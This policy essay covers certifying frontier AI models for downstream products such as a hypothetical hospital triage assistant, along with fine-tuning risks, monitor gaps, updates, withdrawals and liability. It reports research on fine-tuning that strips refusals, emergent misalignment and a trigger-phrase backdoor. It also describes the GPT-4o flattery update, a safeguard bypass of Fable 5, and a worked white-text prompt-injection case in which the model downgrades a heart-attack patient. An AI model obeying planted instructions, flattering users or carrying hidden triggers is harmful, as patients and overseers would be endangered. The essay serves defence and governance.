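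Giving a model more autonomy can make a guarantee inadequate even if the guarantee still holds. If a nurse has to approve each X-ray, a mistaken order wastes a few seconds, but if the assistant orders X-rays by itself, the same mistake exposes a patient to radiation. A limit of 1 mistaken order in 500 may be good enough in the first case and far too high in the second.

### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

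The company might want to fine-tune Larch 5 on past triage notes so that it writes like the hospital's staff. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning may make a model less safe even when the data looks harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary datasets such as Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that developers' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

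After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst safety score on 31.8% of the harmful instructions. The untuned model's rate was 1.8% in another experiment with a different system prompt. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the training data lowered the rate to about 20%, which was still worse than before tuning. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a company that checks one category can't assume much about the rest.

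*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four later studies in which tuning on harmless data also weakened safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that 100 harmless examples can be enough. Refusals collapsed in their experiments, but the models' general ability declined only mildly, so a company that tested only how well its tuned model did its job would see little wrong. Guo and colleagues think the model still detects harmful requests, but that tuning disrupts the pathway from detection to refusal. This would explain why a few safety examples restored refusals. Qi and colleagues had less success with that remedy, so a company shouldn't rely on it without testing.

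Fine-tuning on bad data can also make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first described this effect in 2025, calling it emergent misalignment, and report it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), summarising the work, notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

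The triage company won't train a model on deliberately insecure code, but its 20,000 old notes could easily contain some bad medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 then showed misalignment on a standard test. When the training data was insecure code, 28% of the combinations of model and random starting point showed it. The medical result is less alarming than it looks, because the test asks about safety and harm, which is close to what the models had just learned to get wrong. Only 7 of the 12 also became less truthful. Stopping training early would have prevented the misalignment in 71% of the affected code runs, but in none of the medical runs if the model had to keep at least 90% of what it had learned.

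Several research groups have tested models that others tuned for medicine in good faith. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) measures how often models respond unsafely to high-risk medical queries. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scores them on three-turn conversations in Japanese, with higher scores for safer answers. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) has them control a robot that looks after patients.

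| Test | Tuned model | Effect of medical tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | UltraMedical (8B) | Unsafe responses up 59.6 points |
| | JSL-Med (8B) | Unsafe responses up 10.1 points |
| | Aloe-Beta (8B) | Unsafe responses down 35.8 points, to 23.9% |
| *JMedEthicBench* | II-Medical-8B | Safety score down from 5.60 to 4.50 |
| | II-Medical-32B-Preview | Safety score down from 6.40 to 4.85 |
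| *Robotic Health Attendant Control* | UltraMedical | Safer |
| | Aloe, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM | Less safe |

Aloe-Beta's developers included safety examples in its medical training data, which probably helped. But the comparison is with the base version of Llama 3.1, which had no safety training to lose. The contradiction between the tests matters more to the triage company. UltraMedical did very badly at answering questions and improved at controlling a robot, while the Aloe models did the reverse. A good result on somebody else's benchmark therefore doesn't show that a tuned model is safe in an emergency department.

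Medical tuning can also make a model less fair. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure and showed more demographic bias.

Most of these models are far smaller than a frontier model, so a frontier model may hold up better or worse than they did. It makes sense for a company to try instructions and retrieved documents first, since it can undo either in a minute, and to fine-tune only if they don't work.

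Using a model that someone else has tuned is riskier still. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations have to decide whether to deploy, block or patch such models without complete records of how their suppliers made them. Tests can't fully replace those records. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests in an ordinary test and to 63.3% when the requests contained a secret phrase.

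### A filter can miss what the model misses

Suppose that the assistant summarises files in which a drug allergy is recorded, and leaves the allergy out 1% of the time. The company adds a second model as a filter, to compare each summary with the file. The filter's supplier has tested it and found that it catches 95% of omissions. If the filter's mistakes have nothing to do with the assistant's, the share of files in which an omission reaches the doctor is

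0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

But the supplier probably tested the filter on omissions that it had made up. The assistant's real omissions may be harder to catch, for example because a nurse wrote the allergy as an unusual abbreviation, which the filter can misread too. If the filter catches only half of the cases that the assistant gets wrong, the share is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%,

which is ten times as many. In a hospital with 20,000 such files a year, 100 wrong summaries would get through instead of 10.

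The company therefore needs to measure how often the filter catches this model's failures. That takes time because the failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 5% of them, the company needs to see it catch about 60 failures in a row. At a failure rate of 1%, it will have to run about 6,000 files to collect that many. If it later fine-tunes the assistant, the failures may change, and it will have to measure again.

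The choice of filter matters too. Goel and colleagues (2025), as described by Pacchiardi and colleagues, found that a model scores another model's answers more favourably when the two tend to answer alike. So a second copy of Larch 5 would be a poor filter for the first, and a model from another developer would probably be better. For allergies, the company could also use a simple program that reads the allergy field in the patient's record and searches the summary for the same drug. The program would still miss an allergy mentioned only in a handwritten note, but it is unlikely to fail on the same files as a language model.

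### Testing the finished product and keeping records

Once the company has listed its changes, it should freeze the product and test it as a whole. It should run the main tests twice, once with its filters on and once with them off. The results with the filters off show how often the model itself fails, and so how much the product depends on the filters.

It should also compare each version with the previous one case by case, because an average can hide a lot. Suppose that two versions each choose the right urgency level for 90% of 1,000 past patients. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes:

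*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the share of cases in which both versions are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. In this example *c*_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the versions match on 98% of patients, *κ* is 0.89 and little has changed. If they match on only 84%, *κ* is 0.11. The new version then gets 80 patients wrong whom the old one got right, and vice versa for another 80. Before release, a doctor should check whether the 80 patients it newly gets wrong are mostly elderly or mostly have chest pain.

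The medical regulator will want to trace any answer back to the version that produced it. The company should keep:

- the model build, instructions, retrieved documents, tools and filter settings behind each answer;
- a dated list of changes, with the guarantees that each one put at risk and what the company did about it;
- for any fine-tuning, the purpose, the method, the data and the safety tests;
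- every test result, including the failures and the tests that the company abandoned;
- every occasion on which the product broke a condition of use, and how long it lasted.

In Europe, the dated list may also determine which rules apply. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in service when the postponed requirements take effect will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that can't prove what it changed and when will have trouble claiming this exemption.

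### Regulating companies that modify models

Should the triage company have legal duties as a modifier of the model, as well as its duties as a maker of medical devices? *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) assesses three approaches. It counts anyone who modifies another company's model as a downstream developer, whether they fine-tune it, add software around it or change it in some other way.

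Regulating these companies directly would let a regulator step in when one of them makes a model more dangerous. But there are thousands of them, many are small, and they may not know enough about the original model to recognise the risk.

Alternatively, the law could require frontier developers to guard against risky modifications, for example by restricting or monitoring fine-tuning. Many already do some of this, and the regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise. But this approach wouldn't work well for open-weight models, and cautious developers might ban useful modifications along with risky ones. A frontier developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the training that the law forbids the parent company to do.

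The lightest approach is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing negligence law applies. But few small companies might follow the guidance, and courts develop the law slowly.

Williams and colleagues would begin with guidance and add duties for frontier developers when legislation comes. They would regulate modifiers directly only if evidence of harm builds up, and they admit that verified cases are surprisingly scarce. For that event they sketch a scheme in which a modifier has duties if the original model is itself regulated and the modifier either

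- significantly altered its safeguards, intentionally or knowingly; or
- has other reasons to believe that the modification could have created an unacceptable risk.

Such a company would have to register. It would also have to show either that the risk is still acceptable, perhaps because the frontier developer's safety case still holds, or that it has taken effective measures against the risk.

This is a sensible way to leave most small companies alone, but it would favour those that don't test their tuned models. The fine-tuning experiments are mainly about damage that nobody intended or noticed, so a company that never tests may have no reason to believe that anything is wrong. Williams and colleagues partly address this by counting an explicit warning from the frontier developer as a reason for concern. A certificate could help further if the conditions of use included "no fine-tuning",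 because a company that fine-tuned anyway couldn't claim it hadn't been warned.

The EU already has a rule for when a company that modifies a model takes on a model developer's duties. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations in training) that went into the original model.

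If the modifier doesn't know how many operations it took to train the original model and can't estimate the number, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Oddly, for one of the largest models, trained with 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows the figure may use up to 3.3 × 10^25, ten times as much as one that doesn't.

A modifier above the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one counts as posing it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and that the guidelines are not legally binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

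### Compute as a sign that a certificate no longer applies

The Commission chose this threshold because a company can usually calculate in advance how much compute it will use, and a run of that size probably uses enough new data to raise questions about copyright. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The threshold determines who must do a model provider's paperwork, but it would be a very bad test of whether a guarantee still holds.

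Compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so when a company fine-tunes a whole model, one third of the original compute means about one third of the original data. Suppose Larch 5 learned from 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The threshold is then 5 trillion tokens. At 500 tokens per triage note, the company's 20,000 notes come to 10 million tokens, which is 500,000 times below the threshold. At 500 tokens each, the 100 examples that were enough to break refusals in experiments by Guo and colleagues would be 100 million times below it. Qi and colleagues also deliberately removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in a training run that cost less than $0.20.

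Compute is an unreliable guide to capability as well. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and colleagues of improvements that developers make to a model after its main training. Most of these improvements raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did.

Some changes that matter, such as putting a system to a new use or adding a tool, use no training compute. Suppose a hospital starts using its appointment-booking assistant to rank patients by urgency. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a new use like this can move a system into the high-risk category and bring new legal duties.

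Large fine-tuning runs can also be harmless, or even make a model safer if they include good safety data. Compute is still useful as a backstop, because a company that fine-tunes a model with a third of the original training compute has probably made a different model. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) improves on a compute threshold by proposing a legal test that combines compute with other factors. Williams and colleagues suggest measuring the amount of fine-tuning data instead, which would be easier to count but would miss the same small runs.

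Measuring behaviour directly is better, but the choice of behaviour matters. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare the two models' capabilities across a broad range of tasks. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals but barely affects its general ability, as Guo and colleagues found, that comparison would show almost no change. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can shift while its capabilities stay the same, and leave measuring tendencies to future work. They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. A certificate therefore can't safely permit fine-tuning on "up to 1,000 examples".

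The simplest rule is that any fine-tuning suspends every guarantee about behaviour until the tuned model has passed the original tests again. At an invented price of $1 a trial, repeating the 5,000 documents and 1,500 tasks behind two of Larch 5's guarantees would cost $6,500, which a company of forty people can afford. The company can't run those tests itself, because the test documents are in the confidential annex. The top-level regulator could run them as a service. The company would give the regulator access to the tuned model and get back a failure rate for each guarantee, without seeing the documents. Keeping the documents secret would stop companies from training their models to pass the tests.

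## Handling updates, incidents and withdrawn certificates

Even if the triage company leaves its assistant unchanged after it passes review, the Larch 5 certificate will become less reliable. The frontier developer may change the model or its safeguards. Researchers and attackers will find new weaknesses, so a build that followed one hidden instruction in 5,000 last spring may follow many more once somebody publishes a better attack. The developer will also eventually retire the build, because it won't want to use expensive chips to run an old model with few users.

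New weaknesses force updates, and every update raises doubt about whether the certificate still applies. If somebody finds a way past filter 12, the developer should replace it within days, but the certificate covers only filter 12. The replacement may also cause problems its designers didn't consider. Some farm pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents, so a stricter filter against chemical weapons might block the summary a doctor needs of the notes on a farm worker who has breathed in pesticide.

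### Choosing how to handle an update

With a fixed version, the developer serves the certified build unchanged until the certificate expires, as with Larch 5. This suits products that are expensive to review, including most medical ones. But a fixed version gets no repairs, and it only postpones the change. If 200 products use one build, they must all move to another when its certificate expires, and the application developers will all want their regulators' attention in the same few weeks.

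With advance notice, the developer announces a change some months ahead and runs the old and new versions side by side. This places little burden on the developer and works well for companies that can test the new version themselves. It doesn't work for an urgent security fix, because waiting leaves the vulnerability unfixed. A sensible exception would let the developer replace a filter at once, provided it tells its customers and the top-level regulator the same day.

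A third option is to agree on changes beforehand. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to do this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Under the agency's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

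Such plans suit changes that a company controls and can foresee. The triage company doesn't know what the developer of Larch 5 will change next, so it can't describe the change. It could instead specify the tests that any new build must pass: fewer than 1 hidden instruction obeyed in 1,000, no missed emergencies among 300 selected past patients, and no blocked notes in a set of poisoning cases. If a build fails, the company stays on the old one. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept such a plan. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the agency is considering change control plans for some anticipated changes and, for others, anything from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. The agency also asks how companies should detect changes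 to somebody else's model. One cheap method is to run the same few hundred test letters every night and look for changed answers.

For updates within a model family, the top-level regulator can retest the new build against the original baseline. It should not compare each build only with the one before. If the rule allows each update to be up to 10% worse than its predecessor, ten updates can multiply the failure rate by

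1.1^10 ≈ 2.6,

and testers would probably miss every step. To detect a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000 with reasonable confidence, they would need about 1.3 million trials of each build. A fixed limit is much easier to enforce.

Full recertification is the most expensive option. It makes sense for a newly trained model or a change that undermines an argument in the safety case, such as replacing the monitor the case relied on.

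Fast release cycles make all of these harder. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by the start of December Gray Swan was testing Fable 5.2. If certification takes three months and a new version comes out every five, a certified model is the newest available for only two months. Application developers will be tempted to switch to the newer version before it is certified. The regulator can reduce the delay by starting its tests before release and by repeating only the tests that an update could affect. A new filter, for example, doesn't change how well the model's developer guards its weights. For the triage assistant, a good combination would be a build fixed for about a year, an agreed process for urgent filter changes, and retesting against the baseline before each move to a new build.

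### How an update changed GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on April 28.

People had built custom assistants inside ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents. The update changed how the model underneath these assistants behaved, even though their makers had changed nothing. OpenAI had thought the update too subtle to announce. Companies that used GPT-4o through the developer interface could avoid unannounced changes like this by requesting a dated version.

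Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for flattery, and the company released the update. It later concluded that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

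Retesting against a baseline would have caught the problem only if the baseline had included a measure of flattery. The Larch 5 certificate has no such measure either. A flattering triage assistant might accept a patient's own view that his chest pain is indigestion, and every guarantee in the certificate would still be true. The triage company therefore has to retest its product after an update, even if the top-level regulator has renewed every guarantee. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT, which at least lets companies know when to retest.

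### Reports going up and warnings going down

Suppose a nurse notices that the assistant has lowered a patient's urgency after reading an odd sentence in a referral letter. The hospital tells the triage company, which can't be sure whether the fault is in the model or in its own labelling. The company should send the frontier developer and the top-level regulator the build number, the settings, the letter with the patient's name removed, the assistant's answer, and evidence that the product met the conditions of use. The regulator can then try to reproduce the failure on the bare model. If it succeeds, every product on that build may have the same problem, including the bank's mortgage adviser.

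Pooling reports makes rare defects visible. A defect that occurs once in a million uses would occur about once every three years in a product with 1,000 uses a day, and the developer would probably attribute it to chance. Across 200 such products, it would occur every five days.

The top-level regulator needs a register showing which products use which build, so that it can pass warnings down to the sectoral regulators and developers affected. Aviation authorities can already send a binding directive to every registered owner of an affected aircraft, but a directive that reaches every owner may still not prevent another crash. The first Boeing 737 MAX crash was in October 2018. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots what to do if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, but did not name MCAS, the system responsible. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated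 that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

A warning about an AI model should say which builds are affected, what triggers the failure (as far as secrecy allows), what each product's developer must do, and by when. If the full details would help attackers, the regulator can send a broad instruction first, such as "stop reading attachments", and explain it once most developers have complied.

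Current rules cover parts of this route. When a medical device may have caused a death, an American hospital must tell the FDA and the device's manufacturer within ten working days, and the manufacturer usually has 30 days to file its own report. Neither has to tell the company that made the AI model inside the device. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. They also have a general duty to keep their documentation up to date, but the Act does not expressly require them to warn the companies that build on their models.

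The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same gap. It would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone's life were at imminent risk. The definition covers stolen or altered weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. If a model misread heart attacks in forty hospitals, with one death in each, the developer would probably not have to report it.

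Members of the public, including the triage company, could also submit reports. But only officials with a specific need to know and state attorneys general who had opted in could see them, and the yearly summary for Congress would be anonymised. An update that made a model more flattering, like OpenAI's, would not trigger a new public report on the model. The bill requires one for a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

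### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly products can lose the model they are built on. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

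At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

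The department never published its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely used export-control rules that let it impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The government had sent such letters before, for instance to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He considers the legal argument plausible for model weights but much less certain for use of a model over the internet.

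Accounts differ on what went wrong with the model. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

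Fable 5 was available for three days, then unavailable for almost 19. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a first group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Customers first protested the ban. On June 14 more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift it, saying it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its lost access. Others moved their work to different models. Automated agents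 at Cosmic, a software company, moved to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and would stay there until customers moved them back (Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*). Some companies also reconsidered open models that they could run on their own computers, according to Digital Today.

The damage was limited because few companies had had time to build on a three-day-old model, as Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out. Suspending a year-old model used in 200 hospital products would have done more harm. British hospitals were already piloting the model when it was suspended, according to a post by the MP Alistair Carns quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*. Marc Warner, the head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy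 AI is ever going to be*, that "almost nobody took seriously" the possibility that the United States could simply cut off access.

Most of the explanation came from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration that had alarmed the government. Anthropic had nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter hardly explains why the order was necessary on June 12 but not on June 30. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote only that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's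 "alignment" with American interests. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the administration did not explain its decision or outline what had made the model safe.

A certificate would have helped here. Everyone could have compared Amazon's finding with a published guarantee. A guarantee that safeguards stop a stated share of attacks may still hold when one narrow trick gets past them. The finding would also have gone to the people who had tested the model, whereas Sexton says it went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

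But the certificate would not have remained fully valid after the episode. Fable 5 returned with a different configuration, with a filter that blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. An automated product might not process the notice, and a certificate for Fable 5 would not cover Opus 4.8's answer.

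### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give orders of this kind a statutory basis. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in a House committee in September. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

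The time limits would have made no difference in June, because the government lifted its controls after 18 days. The other requirements would have mattered more. Each order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could also demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

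Amazon's finding might have justified an emergency order on Sacks's account, but surely not on Anthropic's, since a few known software flaws are far less serious than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same would not necessarily rule out an order, because the bill's exception for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

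A government might also be able to get around the bill's safeguards by relying on a security concern less serious than imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's ban on other kinds of restriction applies only to that risk, so the government could argue that its export powers were untouched. Congress would get a copy of each order, but the summary doesn't mention notifying application developers or sectoral regulators, so a hospital could still find out from error messages that the model was gone. Congress should require the government to notify both groups and, before issuing any order that isn't urgent, to consider how a sudden shutdown would affect patients.

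### One defect in two hundred products

Relying on one certified model changes how failures are distributed, even if it doesn't change how many there are. Take 200 products, each with a 1% chance a year that its model turns out to have a serious defect. On average, two products a year are affected. If the defects are unrelated, the chance that ten or more products fail in the same year is about 1 in 25,000. If all 200 use the same model, most years pass without any failure, but each year carries a 1% chance that all of them fail together. Over ten years that chance grows to

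1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

In an emergency, 200 failures usually do more than 200 times the harm of one, so the average isn't all that matters. When one hospital loses its triage system, it can borrow nurses from its neighbours or send ambulances to them, but they can't help if they have lost theirs too. As an illustration, if harm grew with the square of the number of products that fail in the same year, ten failures would do a hundred times the harm of one.

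| How the 200 products are spread | Products affected a year, on average | Chance of any failure in a year | Chance that all 200 fail in the same year | Average yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unrelated models | 2 | 87% | Practically none | 6 |
| Four models, 50 products each | 2 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 103 |
| One model | 2 | 1% | 1% | 400 |

Nobody will ever have 200 frontier models to choose from, but on this assumption, moving from one to four would remove about three-quarters of the harm. The actual benefit would be smaller, because models from different developers are trained on much the same text, and tricks that work on one often work on others. Certifying four models also costs four times as much as certifying one.

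Sharing a model also has advantages, since one report can warn everybody and one repair can fix every product. A top-level regulator shouldn't forbid sharing, but it should publish how many products in each sector depend on each model, so that a health ministry can see when nearly all its emergency departments rely on the same one. No single application developer can work out these numbers alone.

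### Fallback models and staged withdrawal

A product needs a fallback that will still work after whatever makes its main model unavailable. An earlier build from the same developer is the easiest to arrange, and Anthropic's older models kept running in June. But an earlier build may have the same defect, and it won't help if the developer's whole service fails. Another developer's model protects against both problems. If the American government restricted several developers at once, a British hospital would need an open-weight model on its own computers or nurses who can still triage by hand.

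In June, Gartner advised companies to decide whether to accept the vendor's automatic replacement according to the risk of each task, and to pause any task that could not tolerate weaker or different behaviour. It noted that some work would have to go back to people. The triage company should prepare for this in advance by testing the assistant on the fallback model during the original review, checking that the fallback has its own valid certificate, and switching to it for one day every few months to find out what breaks.

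A second model kept as a fallback adds less safety if it shares defects with the first. If each model has a 1% yearly chance of a serious defect and the defects are independent, the chance that both have one in the same year is 0.01%. If a tenth of the defects are common to both models, that chance is about 0.11%, which is eleven times as high but still about a ninth of the risk with no fallback.

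The top-level regulator rarely needs to withdraw a certificate overnight. Suppose a newly found defect in a triage assistant harms 1 patient in 100,000, and the assistant is used in 200 hospitals that each see 300 emergency patients a day. Over two weeks the hospitals see 840,000 patients, and the defect harms about eight of them. If a sudden return to manual triage, by nurses who are out of practice, harms 1 in 20,000, it harms 42 over the same period. With these invented figures, it is much better to keep the assistant running for two weeks while the nurses rehearse. Immediate withdrawal becomes better if attackers start exploiting the defect, because the rate of harm could then rise a hundredfold in a day.

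| Step | What products on the model must do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Add a condition of use and keep running | The products can work around the defect |
| Freeze | Take on no new hospitals or customers | Testers suspect a defect but haven't confirmed it |
| Partial withdrawal | Stop if they are open to the public or act without human approval | The defect is dangerous only in exposed products |
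| Withdrawal by a set date | Move to another certified model before then | The defect can't be repaired but does harm slowly |
| Immediate shutdown | Switch to the fallback at once | Somebody is exploiting the defect and the harm could be severe |

Where it can, the regulator should take these steps separately for each guarantee. Amazon's finding concerned computer security, and few attackers could exploit it through an assistant behind a hospital login. The June order distinguished between users by nationality, which had little to do with how dangerous each use was. Sexton asks that decisions to block a model be time-bound and reversible as far as possible, and partial steps are easier to reverse.

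To choose a step, the regulator needs a measure of how serious a weakness is. After the June episode, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. This is a good start for cyber weapons, but it measures what an attacker gains. Suppose someone could use a referral letter to trick a model into moving a patient down the queue. That weakness would score low on the first criterion because it gives the attacker no new capability, but it could kill the patient. Sectoral regulators should add a score for harm in their field.

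Reinstatement also needs a procedure. When the top-level regulator restores a guarantee, it should publish what changed, which tests it repeated and which configuration the guarantee now covers. The triage company should then rerun its own tests, including those that use the poisoned farm worker's notes, before it stops using the fallback.

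## Settling who is liable and keeping each party careful

By the time the top-level regulator withdraws or repairs a guarantee, a patient may already have been hurt, and somebody has to bear the cost. The rules on who pays also matter before anyone is hurt, because a company that expects to pay for a failure has more reason to prevent it.

### One failure and four possible payers

Suppose a man of 58 arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and a referral letter. The letter is six pages of typed English, and the triage assistant correctly labels it as a document. But somebody has tampered with the clinic's letter template, adding an instruction in white text for any AI system to rate the patient as routine. Larch 5 follows the instruction, and the nurse accepts the rating. The man waits five hours with an untreated heart attack, and the damage costs him $2 million in care and lost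 earnings.

The product met every condition of use, and the certificate may still be true. It allows the model to obey up to 1 planted instruction in 1,000, and one case isn't enough to tell whether the real rate is higher. Whoever planted the sentence ought to pay, but the police may never find them. That leaves four parties who might be liable, apart from anything the hospital owes for the nurse's decision.

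| Who bears the $2 million | What the patient gets | What the payer might do differently |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Nothing | Very little, since he can't inspect the software or choose another |
| The triage company | As much as its assets and insurance allow | Strip white text from letters; have a doctor confirm low ratings for chest pain |
| The frontier developer | Probably the full amount | Retrain the model or improve its filter; or stop selling to hospitals |
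| The top-level regulator | The full amount, from taxpayers or a levy | Test for longer; or refuse to certify anything doubtful |

None of these answers makes every party careful. If the triage company always pays, the frontier developer loses a reason to fix a weakness that only it can fix. If the frontier developer always pays, the triage company has less reason to strip out white text, even though a programmer could do it in an afternoon.

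### Should certification protect a company from lawsuits?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Nobody could bring a tort claim (a lawsuit over a wrongful injury) against a certified developer for harm that arose from other people's misuse of its models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every developer that body had certified would lose protection too, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

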